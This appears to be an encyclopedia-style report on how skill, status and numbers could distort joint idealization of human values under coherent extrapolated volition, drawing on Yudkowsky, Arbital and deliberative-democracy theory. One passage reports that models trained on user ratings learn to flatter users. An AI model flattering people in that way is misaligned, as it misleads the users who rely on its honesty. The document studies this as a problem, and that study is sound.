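# Unequal persuasive influence when people's values are idealized jointly

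## What it means to idealize people's values together

A person's idealized values are what that person would value after learning more, thinking longer and reflecting under better conditions. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a very advanced AI should act on people's idealized values rather than on what people ask for today. The best known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would do what humanity's idealized wishes agree on. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Any such proposal has to specify whether the imagined people reflect alone or together. If they reflect together, they influence one another, some more than others. Those who argue well, have high status or belong to large groups may pull everyone else's idealized values toward their own.

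### Why follow idealized wishes at all

People often ask for things they would not want if they knew more. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you expect your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. In another version, the orange juice is there but poisonous, so bringing it would harm your friend.

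Idealizing someone's values is easiest when they are only missing a fact. Arbital also lists considering more arguments and knowing itself better as ways a mind could improve. Someone bent on revenge against another family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. The other person in that talk decides what to say and how to say it.

With a powerful AI, literal obedience could also make today's mistakes permanent. Arbital considers what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such an AI. If they had given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and people today may be just as wrong about something. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, concludes that designers should not program in any one moral theory, but should build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want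 it to have. Ordinary AI products already show a gap between people's wishes and their considered values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that users say they value honesty in an AI but rate agreement more highly in the moment, so models that learn from those ratings learn to flatter.

Not everyone accepts the remedy. Kazeev and Phan themselves prefer fixed requirements of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, because CEV would still judge what is correct by what humans want. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that reflection reliably improves people's ethics, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that it is wrong to have children. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, accept an AI that helps users live up to their own higher goals if the users have authorized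 it, but object to one that defines those goals for them. These objections apply even to one person reflecting alone, and groups add a further difficulty.

### Extrapolation and aggregation

Extrapolation is the procedure that works out a person's idealized values from their present mind. The extrapolator is the system, presumably an AI, that carries out extrapolation and chooses what information and arguments people encounter during it. Aggregation is the rule, such as a majority vote, that combines many people's values into one guide for action.

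Extrapolation and aggregation can each happen without the other. Fetching lemonade for one friend involves extrapolation but no aggregation. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested aggregation without extrapolation, which he called "coherent aggregated volition". A wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by pedrochaves, radical_negative_one and Kaj_Sotala describes it as combining humanity's present goals and beliefs. Goertzel objected to extrapolation because most people are inconsistent, so one person could develop into many different idealized people, and someone would have to choose among them.

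A proposal that both idealizes and combines people's values can start with either step. Individual-first idealization extrapolates each person's values separately, then combines the results. Joint idealization extrapolates people's values while they talk to and influence one another from the start, so that their values change together. Much of the combining then happens during the reflection, and a formal rule at the end only has to handle whatever disagreement remains.

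According to Baum, the designers of such an AI must make some decisions themselves, including whether people reflect alone or deliberate as a group. He thinks they cannot leave these decisions to the process, because the way they set it up already determines how it will handle them. He compares this to the history of voting rights, in which women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

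### Three people and one question

An invented example shows why the order matters. Ines, Marek and Joan disagree about whether people may raise animals for food, and an AI will set the rules according to their idealized values. Ines thinks it is wrong and wants a ban. Marek would allow it under strict welfare standards. Joan wants no rules at all because her priority is cheap food for poor families.

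Suppose they reflect separately. The extrapolator gives each of them the facts about farming and animal minds, and as many years as they need. Ines keeps her objection and can now defend it better. Marek raises his standards. Joan gives up her belief that animals barely feel pain, but cheap food still matters more to her. The AI then holds a vote between each pair of options. Marek and Joan prefer strict standards to a ban, and Ines and Marek prefer them to no rules, so strict standards win both votes.

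That result depends on people's second choices. Joan might rank strict standards last, below even a ban, because they would make meat a luxury for the rich. A ban would then beat strict standards, strict standards would beat no rules, and no rules would beat a ban, each by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Baum uses to show that a set of individual views does not always yield one group view. Even with individual-first idealization, someone must still pick an aggregation rule, and that rule can decide the outcome.

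Now suppose that the same three people reflect together, starting from the same facts and Joan's original ranking. Marek is a trial lawyer. Joan is a doctor whom the other two have admired for years. Ines speaks slowly and dislikes quarrels. After a very long conversation, Joan has moved somewhat toward Marek's view, Ines has given up her objection, and all three favour strict standards.

| | At the start | After reflecting alone | After reflecting together |
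|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ban | Ban | Strict standards |
| Marek | Strict standards | Stricter standards | Strict standards |
| Joan | No rules | No rules | Strict standards |
| Result | None yet | Standards win, two votes to one against each rival | Standards win unanimously |

The AI allows farming under welfare standards in both versions. Only the joint version leaves nobody who thinks that this is wrong.

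### Skill, status and numbers

Ines might have changed her mind for any of three reasons that have little to do with whether she was right.

Marek is better at arguing than Ines. He can find the weak premise in her case within seconds, and she can't do the same to his. This skill would help him argue for any position, so if he had started out opposing meat, the group might well have ended up banning it. Nobody knows whether extrapolation would narrow the gap between them. Ines would know more and think faster, but so would Marek, and the gap could stay the same.

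Because Joan has status, her remarks influence Ines more than the same words from a stranger would, even if Joan argues badly or says little. A doctor's status may be good evidence that she is right about pain in animals, but much poorer evidence that she is right about whether that pain matters.

The remaining source of unequal influence is the number of people who hold each view. Marek and Joan disagree about much else, but both think that killing an animal for food can be acceptable, so Ines is outnumbered on that point. The imbalance can be greater in larger groups. If 900 people in a population of 1,000 hold one view and 100 hold another, anyone who talks with ten others at random will meet, on average, about nine people from the majority and one from the minority. Most of the persuasive pressure therefore favors the majority view, even if every speaker is equally eloquent and respected.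 If the procedure ends in a vote, the majority's size gives it a second advantage. Baum raises the extreme case in which AIs with a say in the process come to outnumber all the humans, because software is easy to copy.

In real groups these sources of influence occur together. A large group is likely to contain more good advocates, and its members may give one another status. An experimenter can still separate them. Giving the same speaker a better or worse argument tests skill, giving the same argument to a more or less respected speaker tests status, and having more people repeat it tests numbers.

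### Being outvoted and being changed

The AI doesn't act on Ines's values in either version of the story. When the three reflect alone, she keeps her values, but the other two outvote her. When they reflect together, she ends up no longer holding those values.

Outvoting has familiar dangers, including what Baum calls "tyranny of the majority", but an aggregation rule can help by taking account of how much people care. According to Arbital, a CEV need not be a majority vote, and a few people with a strong preference might outweigh many with a weak one. In an example close to Ines's position, the entry says that an animal-rights activist should not have to seize control of the procedure to see animals protected, since most of humanity would gain little from hurting them. But such a rule can only weigh preferences that exist after the extrapolation, so it can't count Ines's objection if she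 has stopped objecting by then.

The difference may take time to appear. Suppose that years later someone learns to grow meat cheaply without animals. Marek and Joan would then lose almost nothing from a ban on animal farming. If Ines still holds her old view, she could get the ban under a rule that weighs strength of preference. If the conversation changed her mind, no one will ask for the ban, and the farms will stay open although hardly anyone would miss them.

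When joint reflection removes disagreement, it also affects how much the AI does. Where extrapolated wishes conflict, Arbital recommends that the AI leave the matter alone, much as it would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. An AI that followed this advice might set no farming rules if three people reflected separately and still disagreed, but set them if joint reflection made the three unanimous. So if Marek wears Ines down, he gains a supporter and also gives the AI grounds to act where it would otherwise have held back.

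This second kind of loss is hard to detect from the result. A two-to-one vote at least records that somebody objected, but here the joint reflection ends with all three people sharing one view, as it would if it had succeeded. Asking Ines does not help much, because she will sincerely say that she used to be mistaken, whether Marek showed her a real flaw in her reasoning or she grew tired of disagreeing with two people she liked.

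The inspector could compare the joint result with what Ines concluded alone. This would show that the other people influenced the result, but not whether their influence harmed her. Extrapolation is meant to let people's values change, and people commonly discover that they are wrong through others. Baum doubts that group deliberation tends to do better, because groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members. He also observes that individuals working largely alone produced much of the most distinguished moral philosophy. This is a reason to take Ines's solitary conclusion seriously, but not to treat it as the correct answer and judge the joint result against it.

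### Where evidence can come from

Nobody has idealized people's values, either jointly or individually. Arbital regards CEV as far too difficult a goal for anyone's first attempt at building an advanced AI, and Kazeev and Phan object that it "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". Perhaps the nearest thing available today is a conversation among language models playing citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares such conversations with a real deliberative poll, in which ordinary people give their opinions before and after discussing an issue. It finds that a simulation can look like deliberation without matching the opinions of the population it represents. It also finds that neither looking like deliberation nor matching the population's opinions guarantees that the simulated citizens change their positions because of what the others say.

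The evidence on unequal influence is indirect. The 2004 proposal shows what social interaction was meant to contribute. Philosophers have argued about when one person's influence over another's values is unfair, and about what persuasion might do to moral reflection over the long run. Modellers can calculate a person's influence weight, the share of a group's final view that traces back to that person's starting view, but only after assuming how people respond to one another. Experimenters can vary status, numbers and arguments separately in human groups, but usually over a short period and on questions that matter little to the participants. Juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies deal with weightier questions, but researchers have less control over who says what to whom. Studies of AI persuaders and mediators are relevant to the extrapolator, which would choose the arguments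 that everyone meets. The people in all these studies have ordinary knowledge and limited time, so applying any finding to idealized people requires a further argument about which habits would survive idealization.

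## What the 2004 proposal says about social influence

Yudkowsky wrote up CEV as work in progress that he expected to revise within weeks, and in one passage of the final text he retracts some of his own rules. The core of the proposal is one sentence about what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Only the last of these conditions involves other people. He explains it in three short paragraphs and returns to it in scattered remarks.

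### The padded cell

Yudkowsky wants the AI to include people's interactions with others when it extrapolates who they would become, rather than model someone who made every decision "alone in a padded cell". People predictably deal with other people, so including these interactions makes the forecast more realistic. It also lets the forecast account for the social forces that make people nicer and for what he calls memetic forces, the ways ideas spread from person to person.

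These reasons can conflict. Realism is a reason to bring in every social force, including flattery, fashion and the habit of deferring to a doctor on moral questions, while niceness is a reason to bring in only some. Yudkowsky allows for leaving some out, since people's extrapolated wishes might be not to extrapolate them. His example is a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show, so he evidently doesn't think everything that wins an audience belongs in the process. But he names no other force to leave out, and he doesn't specify who would talk to whom, for how long, or whether everyone would be heard.

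Another clause might let each person do some of the selecting. Before determining what Fred, the paper's stock character, wants, the procedure would determine which of his desires he wants counted. Ines, who opposed animal farming until she talked with Marek and Joan, might want it to ignore any view she adopted only because she was tired of arguing. Yudkowsky puts this step early in the order of evaluation, so it could happen before Marek influences her. But Ines has little idea today which pressures would work on her, and by the time she is better informed, she may already have spent years with Marek.

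Yudkowsky describes a similar circularity in defining wisdom. People can't start with the definition they would choose if they were wiser, so they have to start with their present judgment and improve it in rounds. Likewise, the first round of a joint idealization must include some social forces that nobody has yet judged. If eloquence and status shape that round, they also shape the people who later decide whether eloquence and status should count.

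A later forum post, *CEV: Coherence Versus Extrapolation*, objects that the clause about growing up together hides the difficulty of reconciling people's ideals. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbors in much the same way, but each one's ideal universe would be hell for the others. Extrapolation moves people toward questions about the ideal universe, where they differ most, and the clause is supposed to reconcile them. If the post is right, agreement at the end would depend heavily on social interaction, and so on who has influence in it. The post proposes finding what humanity's wishes have in common first and extrapolating only then. Nobody could then argue a minority out of its view before the wishes were combined, though a view that few people share today might be lost at the first step.

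### Separate minds and shared growth

The paper supports both individual-first and joint idealization. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many "extrapolated individual volitions", where a volition is roughly what this report calls a person's idealized values. That sounds like extrapolating each person and comparing the results. The first of the ten answers at the end of the paper also suggests this. In it, he imagines the AI adding knowledge to a detailed model of each mind. The AI has the person sit and think for a year, or looks at their opinions after fifty more years of growing up.

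His ninth answer lists reasons why people's wishes might come to agree. Some disagreements rest on wrong guesses about facts or poor solutions to problems. Others come from impulses people would rather not have, or from decisions they would not want the procedure to count. The list does not include persuasion by other people, and everything on it could happen to someone reflecting alone.

The tenth answer points toward joint idealization. Yudkowsky writes that he pictures an attempt to extrapolate "individual minds and their social interaction", and that the AI's target is the volition of a population, not of any one individual. In the mailing-list post *Re: Collective Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) adds that the question is what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is broader than what it would want. The post supports joint idealization less than it seems to, since he preferred "decide"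 mainly because human choices do not fit the tidy mathematical functions that economists use to describe wants, and the post does not discuss how people influence one another.

The passages are consistent if "individual" means only that each volition belongs to one person. Ines would end up with her own volition, but she would have reached it alongside other people. This seems the best reading, because the padded cell passage makes little sense if each person reflects alone. This reading leaves open how closely the AI would follow any one person. Yudkowsky thinks the extrapolation might produce something like a vote among individual volitions, or the AI might only estimate a statistical picture of humankind. He also expects some fine details of a person's mind may not matter, because they would not cohere with the rest of humanity. An unusual moral conviction could be one of those details.

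If the people around someone influence how their values develop, the same person could end up with different idealized values. Goertzel (2005), in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, imagines that very intelligent minds tend to settle into a small number of end points, and that a person's surroundings determine which one they reach. For Ines, those surroundings include Marek and Joan. Goertzel is not comfortable choosing the end point that most people reach across all plausible surroundings.

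Yudkowsky has a partial answer to this. He uses "spread" for unpredictability in an extrapolated volition, and he wants the AI to leave options open where spread is large. Measuring spread can detect influence that depends on whom a person happens to meet, but not an advantage that the same people have everywhere. Suppose the extrapolator placed Ines in a thousand different imagined groups, and she always ended up agreeing with the best speaker. Her views would vary with the speaker, so spread would be large and the AI would have reason not to rely on them. But a large majority would be present in nearly every group, and if it won her over each time, her change of mind would be predictable and would show no spread.

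### Protections for those who disagree

Yudkowsky says that a few people's strong preferences can outweigh many people's weak ones. For example, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. "Muddle" is his word for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if you offered it but complain if you didn't.

The 2004 proposal gives no formula for weighing the number of people who hold a view against how strongly they hold it. If the AI simply multiplied the two, each member of a 10% minority would have to care six times as much as each member of a 60% majority to balance them. If joint reflection then persuaded half of the minority to join the majority, the majority would grow to 65%, and each of the remaining 5% would have to care thirteen times as much.

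Persuasion can weaken a minority even without converting anyone. Under Yudkowsky's rules, opposition counts for less when it is muddled, and a wish counts for more when strong emotion or a settled philosophy supports it. So if Marek only leaves Ines torn between two positions, her objection counts for less. A practiced arguer is also more likely to have a settled philosophy, which gives his wishes more weight.

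Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward a specific future. He imagines an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that evidence, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The lower threshold for prevention might help a wish to stop animal farming, provided that someone still holds it.

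Even these protections were provisional. When he revised himself, Yudkowsky reclassified the rules about agreement as features of a nice place to live, which the first version of the procedure might not include. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people could never remove that requirement and would be stuck with whatever the programmers had first chosen. A side that won strongly enough might therefore need the power to rewrite the procedure entirely. That power would make it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes, but a large majority could also use it to remove the rules that protect everyone else.

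As a final protection, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether a finished theory would call for one. He would let the programmers stop the process before the AI takes over, but not steer it, because steering it would amount to taking over the world.

A Last Judge could catch a catastrophe more easily than a case like Ines's. Yudkowsky expects that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. In his comparison, if Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A sensible judge would therefore have to discount some of their shock. In Ines's case, the judge might not be shocked at all, because they would see regulated farms and people who all approve of them.

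Goertzel thought a judge who could only answer yes or no was too blunt. He proposed that humanity study the results of a first extrapolation, and that the AI then extrapolate the people who had studied them. This would repeat until successive results roughly agreed. Living people would then have a part in deciding their own fate, after reading what a very powerful AI predicts they will come to believe.

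Yudkowsky was concerned about what one overwhelmingly persuasive speaker could do to living people. He guessed that it would hurt people if a CEV argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, and he wanted them to invent their own philosophies. But he proposed no similar protection for the imagined people whose conversations would determine what the AI does.

### The 80% and the 20%

Yudkowsky comes closest to Ines's problem when he asks what would happen if most people were selfish. He supposes that only 20% of humanity cares about niceness, or would care after extrapolation. The other 80% would not vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because the voters themselves would lose nothing. They might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to "ensure that the 20% also grew into selfish bastards". He calls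 this a real possibility under CEV as he understood it at the time.

The 20% would still object if the majority took away their votes, and a Last Judge might hear the objection. But if the majority made the 20% grow up selfish, there would be a single strong, unmuddled wish and no one would object, which would satisfy all of Yudkowsky's rules about agreement.

In his example the majority acts by voting, so it needs numbers but no skill or status. Joint idealization could produce the same change without a vote. The 20% would spend most of their imagined lives among the other 80%, and might come to resemble them without anyone planning it.

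Social influence also gives Yudkowsky some hope. He suggests that a nice 20% of people might be enough to explain the famous cases of niceness that everyone likes to remember and pass on, and he repeats that the extrapolation can include social forces if people want it to. If people admire kindness and retell stories about it, a small minority could move everyone else toward its values. Unequal influence would then have the effect he hopes growing up together will have. But nothing in the clause would let kindness spread from the 20% while keeping selfishness from spreading to them.

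In the questions and answers at the end of the paper, Christian Rovner presses Yudkowsky on the obvious remedy, a bill of rights. Yudkowsky replies in the fourth answer that the AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in one, and that if most extrapolated people do not, the majority might win. He says that if the programmers wrote the right in beforehand, they would be taking control, and he expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that extrapolated humanity would adopt its own bill of rights in the next version of the procedure.

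Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He would want those programmers to extrapolate everyone's values instead of writing in their own convictions, so he thinks he must do the same. This is a strong argument against letting programmers choose the outcome, but a weaker one against a right that protects people's ability to reach their own conclusions, since a devout programmer and an atheist could both want that protection for themselves.

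Rovner makes a demand of roughly this kind. If a minority believes in a right, he wants that belief to have power only over the minority's own members. Yudkowsky answers that this would already build an individual arrangement into the structure. He is correct that it would be a choice made in advance, but so is leaving the right out, and he concedes elsewhere that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. A bill of rights that people adopt after growing up together will protect what they value by then, which may not include what the 20% valued at the start.

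### From collective to individual, but not back

Yudkowsky's main argument for starting collectively is that it would let people undo more mistakes. An AI that gave every individual their own wish would need rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when individuals affect one another. He argues that without a collective decision nobody could rewrite those rules, so the programmers would have to get them right forever on the first try. A collective procedure could later decide to become an individual one. He calls this "a one-way hatch" and tells Rovner that he would favor starting with individuals if the hatch opened the other way.

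The argument is sound, but only against an arrangement in which each person's wish governs separately. Individual-first idealization still ends in one combined guide for action. Following that guide could mean rewriting the procedure, giving chimpanzees a vote (one of Yudkowsky's examples of a later decision), or having everyone reflect together in the next round.

If anything, worry about steps that are hard to reverse favors having people reflect separately first, since they can still choose to reflect together later. Joint reflection is harder to undo. The AI might keep a record of Ines's original mind and could extrapolate it again without the others. But the decision to do so would be up to the people produced by the joint reflection, and they might see no reason to.

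Yudkowsky's better argument against separate extrapolation concerns infants. A six-month-old infant does not yet want to become an adult human. If the AI extrapolated only what is in the infant's mind, it might arrive at a very intelligent but alien infant with no wish for what adults would call rescue. Growing up requires other people, who influence the child without its consent. He makes similar points about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He adds that such influence is a deep part of human life and that he would be reluctant to discard it.

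This shows that some people need others in order to have idealized values we would recognize, but not that an adult like Ines has to reflect alongside everyone who disagrees with her. A designer could imagine infants being raised among other people and still let adults reflect separately, but would have to decide who raises the infants. Even if each person's values were extrapolated separately, they could still be influenced in other ways, such as by the extrapolator's choice of arguments.

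### Wisdom and informal weight

Samantha Atkins, another questioner, suggested that the best vision might belong to a rare individual or group. In his eighth answer, Yudkowsky says he strongly dislikes weighting people by wisdom and kindness because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Programmers who set the criteria would be taking over the world by proxy, and giving extra weight to people who judge themselves wise would be no better. Extrapolated humanity could still adopt such weights by majority vote. He would rather extrapolate everyone toward the people they wish they were, since even the best people today might not be good enough.

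That rules out weights that the programmers assign, but people also give one another weight informally. Yudkowsky observes that many people see some individuals as wiser and kinder than others. Suppose that Ines, Marek and Joan each express their view as a number, and the AI averages the three numbers. With no discussion, each person's starting view has an influence weight of one third. Suppose instead that Ines and Marek both admire Joan and move halfway to her position, while she stays where she is. The AI still counts the three people equally, but Joan's starting view now makes up all of her own final view and half of each of the others', so its influence weight is two thirds. Ines's and Marek's starting views have a weight of one sixth each.

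No programmer chose to give Joan more influence, and Ines and Marek each kept their vote. They may have been right to listen to her. Yudkowsky objected to official weights because someone would have to define wisdom for everyone else. Here Ines and Marek defined it for themselves, and he does not say whether he would object to that.

### The Arbital version

The restatement on Arbital opens with a different list, which omits the clause about growing up together. Yudkowsky edited this entry with others, and its current version dates from August 2023. On its opening list, people would know what the AI knows, think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The entry later lists the main directions in which to extrapolate an individual, and these do not require contact with other people either.

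Yudkowsky does not return to the clause in the rest of the Arbital entry. Other people appear in an example where a long talk cures someone of a wish for revenge, and later as voters and negotiators, but he never calls for a model of how people would change one another's values. He also rejects predicting what civilization would think in a thousand years, partly because everyone might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. He counts only change in a valid direction, such as change that follows from learning new facts. This is in tension with the 2004 argument that a realistic forecast should include social life. He does not explain the omission, so it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind or just left the clause out of a shorter definition.

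Arbital does make more allowance for selfish majorities. It describes a case in which 90% of extrapolated people would accept a world where they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. Unlike the 2004 paper, which rejected adjustments to the procedure, Arbital suggests extrapolating everyone with equal weight, then separately extrapolating the people who contributed to the project and giving them one vote, for or against the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. The contributors vote on that version too, and a second rejection shuts the AI down.

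The contributors would also be partly insulated from other people's influence, whether or not anyone intended it. Because the AI extrapolates them as a separate group, the other 90% could not change the contributors' values before the contributors vote. Ines would benefit only if she had helped to build the AI, and even then the vote is meant only for blocking outcomes too horrible to allow.

Arbital also shows how bargaining meant to protect minorities can give too much power to people who feel strongly. In this approach, representatives of different views bargain, each using their limited influence on what they care about most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament of this kind in which, if the participants fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to be dictator. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people truly want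 to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 and hell is worth −100, a random dictator gives everyone else an expected value of at most 0.99 − 1, which is slightly below zero. The 1% could then demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm.

The closest thing to a rule about persuasion is in a companion entry, Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which separates valid arguments from "arguments that merely change our minds". For example, a superintelligence might find a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the human brain, and a change of values caused by watching it should not count. People would tell the two kinds of argument apart using conditions they themselves would endorse.

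This would exclude the crudest forms of influence. It might also exclude deference to Joan, if Ines agreed that a doctor's status is not an argument about what matters morally. It would do less to limit Marek's influence, since he may never use an invalid argument. The weak points he finds in Ines's case may be real, even if no one notices equally real ones in his own.

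## When influence over another person's values is unfair

Unequal influence can be fair. Suppose five friends add up a restaurant bill and four forget the wine. When the fifth points this out, the others should all change their answer, so her starting view gets an influence weight of one, and nobody has a complaint. Marek, too, may have seen something about animals that Ines missed. An observer has to know how he changed her mind, as well as how far, to judge whether he treated her unfairly.

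Suppose Ines came to oppose animal farming after a summer job in a slaughterhouse. She tells Marek that nobody may kill an animal for food. He answers that combine harvesters kill field mice, so she breaks her own rule whenever she eats bread. Then he skillfully describes a farmer who knows each of his cows by name. Ines can't think of a reply, and over the following weeks she gives up her objection to animal farming.

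Marek knows of a reply. Some philosophers distinguish between deaths a person aims at and deaths a person merely foresees, and farmers who harvest wheat don't aim to kill mice. He thinks this distinction is confused. He also suspects that Ines would find the reply convincing, so he doesn't mention it.

### Four tests

One common idea is that influence is unfair if it bypasses a person's reasoning. Marek's point about the mice doesn't bypass Ines's reasoning, because she follows the point and it exposes a real problem with her rule. The farmer might, since a vivid description can move her without giving her a reason.

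This test lets some bad influence through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists threatening to withdraw a friendship among everyday manipulative tactics, but someone who gives in to that threat may be reasoning perfectly well. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a philosophical paper, holds that counterexamples seriously undermine the accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason and as hidden influence. The test is also too strict. Nobody argued with Ines in the slaughterhouse either, and it is hard to rule out the influence of Marek's farmer without also ruling out much of what she learned that summer.

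Another test is whether the influence depends on who speaks rather than on what they say. Imagine that Ines reads Marek's words without knowing who wrote them. If they move her just as much, he passes, whereas Joan, whose remarks carry weight because people admire her, might not. But Marek's skill is in the words themselves, so removing his name doesn't remove it. It would be more revealing to imagine Marek arguing the other side. If he could have argued Ines into an even stricter ban just as easily, her final view depends mostly on which side he happened to take. Estlund (2006), in *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, treats rhetorical skill much like power and thinks that, other things equal, neither should increase an idea's influence.

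A third approach is to ask whether Ines would reject the influence if she learned how it worked. She would probably reopen the question if she heard that Marek had held back a reply because it might convince her, but she might not mind if she heard only that he has practised cross-examination for twenty years. Marshall suggests in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that a person's rational and fully informed consent could make even underhanded rhetorical tricks permissible.

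People can also reject influence that was fair. Marshall argues that people hold on to many political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their place in a group. If most of Ines's friends are animal-rights activists, she has a motive to resent any account of how she lost her view. Marshall thinks this leaves even an honest persuader without a good option. Ignoring her personal reasons is insensitive, raising them openly insults her as a thinker, and quietly working on them is manipulation. He still favors persuasion, but he thinks the persuader often ends up with something to apologize for.

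The last test is whether the influence would survive an equally able reply. Suppose an advocate as good as Marek explains to Ines the difference between aiming at a death and foreseeing it. If she returns to her old view, Marek persuaded her partly because nobody in the conversation could answer him. This test covers both the influence he gained through skill and the influence he gained by not mentioning the reply.

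This test has weaknesses too. A belief that gives way to an able reply may still be true, since a good enough lawyer might persuade the four friends that the restaurant never charges for wine. One excellent reply may do little against a view that nine other people keep repeating. If Ines finds both advocates convincing, her answer might depend on who spoke last. But an extrapolator could at least run this test, by imagining the same conversation with and without the second advocate. Asking whether an influence bypassed her reasoning requires a theory of reasoning, and asking whether she would reject the influence relies on her own verdict, which Marek may already have affected.

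### The ideal speech situation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an "ideal speech situation", a discussion without unfair influence. The online encyclopedia WordDisk lists its rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No one may use coercion to stop others from exercising these rights. Estlund summarizes the ideal as an equal say for everyone affected, free from prejudice and from the effects of wealth, power and dishonesty. On Habermas's view, a law is legitimate if everyone could have agreed to it in such a discussion.

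Joint idealization also relies on what people would agree on under better conditions. But Habermas insisted that a philosopher can't credibly claim to know what an ideal discussion would produce unless people actually hold discussions. Estlund adds that the further those discussions fall short of the ideal, the more the philosopher's own perspective biases the conclusion. The designer of an extrapolator would be in the philosopher's position, predicting the outcome of a discussion nobody has held.

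In *The Market and the Forum*, the political theorist Jon Elster doubts that agreement is a good sign, because people may change what they really want after seeing which way the majority is going. A majority could even consist of conformists who would each have broken away if there had been a minority to join. He would therefore tend to trust a democratic decision more if some people voted against it than if it was unanimous. An AI that treated unanimity as its strongest grounds for acting would be doing the opposite.

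Estlund argues that real discussions shouldn't always copy the ideal as closely as possible. He draws on the problem of the second best in economics, where meeting the remaining conditions of an ideal arrangement after one has failed can make the result worse. Suppose that rich farm interests draw legislators toward subsidies by funding their campaigns. If the opponents confine themselves to calm reasoning, money may decide the outcome. Estlund would let them go outside the assembly and play recordings of cash registers and mooing cattle. That makes the debate less like an ideal discussion, but it may bring the decision closer to the one an ideal discussion would reach. He compares the general idea to two people pointing guns at each other's heads. Each threat limits what the other can achieve, even though the two people aren't freely exchanging reasons.

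If Marek's skill can't be removed, giving Ines and Marek identical rules may be less fair than giving Ines a coach or more time. On Estlund's account, the ideal is still useful because comparing a real conversation with it shows where the conversation has gone wrong.

Estlund supports strict rules of debate in formal settings such as legislatures, where it is clear who is taking part and easy to monitor them. A joint idealization would meet these conditions better than any parliament. But Estlund also relies on there being freer places outside such settings, with room for a filmmaker who works on people's emotions and an anarchist who refuses to discuss what is best for the nation. If people spend their entire imagined lives inside the procedure, there are no such places, and Ines has nowhere to set up a loudspeaker.

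### Equal rules and unequal speakers

The rules of the ideal speech situation let everyone speak, but they don't give anyone the skill to speak well. Sanders (1997) objects that supporters of deliberation cannot guarantee equal opportunity to everyone who wants to take part. She argues that deliberation works as intended only in a society already committed to equality, and that deliberation alone can't create this commitment. Where the commitment is weak, deliberation may weaken it further.

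The philosopher Iris Marion Young objects to giving argument such high standing. *Norms of deliberation as culturally specific*, a page from the college course Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her charge that theorists who restrict discussion to critical argument "assume a cultural bias". She wants to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. Ines could then describe her summer in the slaughterhouse without first turning it into a principle. But Marek may also be the better storyteller, and Young's rules would let him talk about his farmer too.

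Another of Young's arguments helps Ines more. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young argues that people in different social positions know different things about their society, and that sharing this knowledge can correct the biases of dominant groups. Asking everyone to set their differences aside for the common good loses that knowledge. A designer might want to hide from the group that Joan is a doctor, so that her status carries no weight. But hiding everyone's history would also hide that Ines is the only one who has worked in a slaughterhouse.

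Lupia and Norton (2017), in *Inequality is Always in the Room*, argue that equal rights to speak can increase inequalities of power. Skilled people will probably sway the rest unless the group watches for differences in skill and adopts rules to offset them. Listeners also form impressions from a speaker's clothes, race and age before hearing a word. Some people agree because they are hungry, have children waiting at home or feel attracted to someone in the room. Experimenters have measured some of these inequalities, but the question here is which would survive idealization. We can imagine an Ines who is never hungry and never forgets what someone said an hour ago, but Marek may still be the better speaker.

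Better reasoning would not make up for a loaded question either. Lupia and Norton observe that a meeting to find common ground for the United Kingdom has no real place for a Scottish nationalist. Similarly, if the extrapolator asked Ines, Marek and Joan which welfare standards farms should meet, the question itself would rule out Ines's position before the discussion began.

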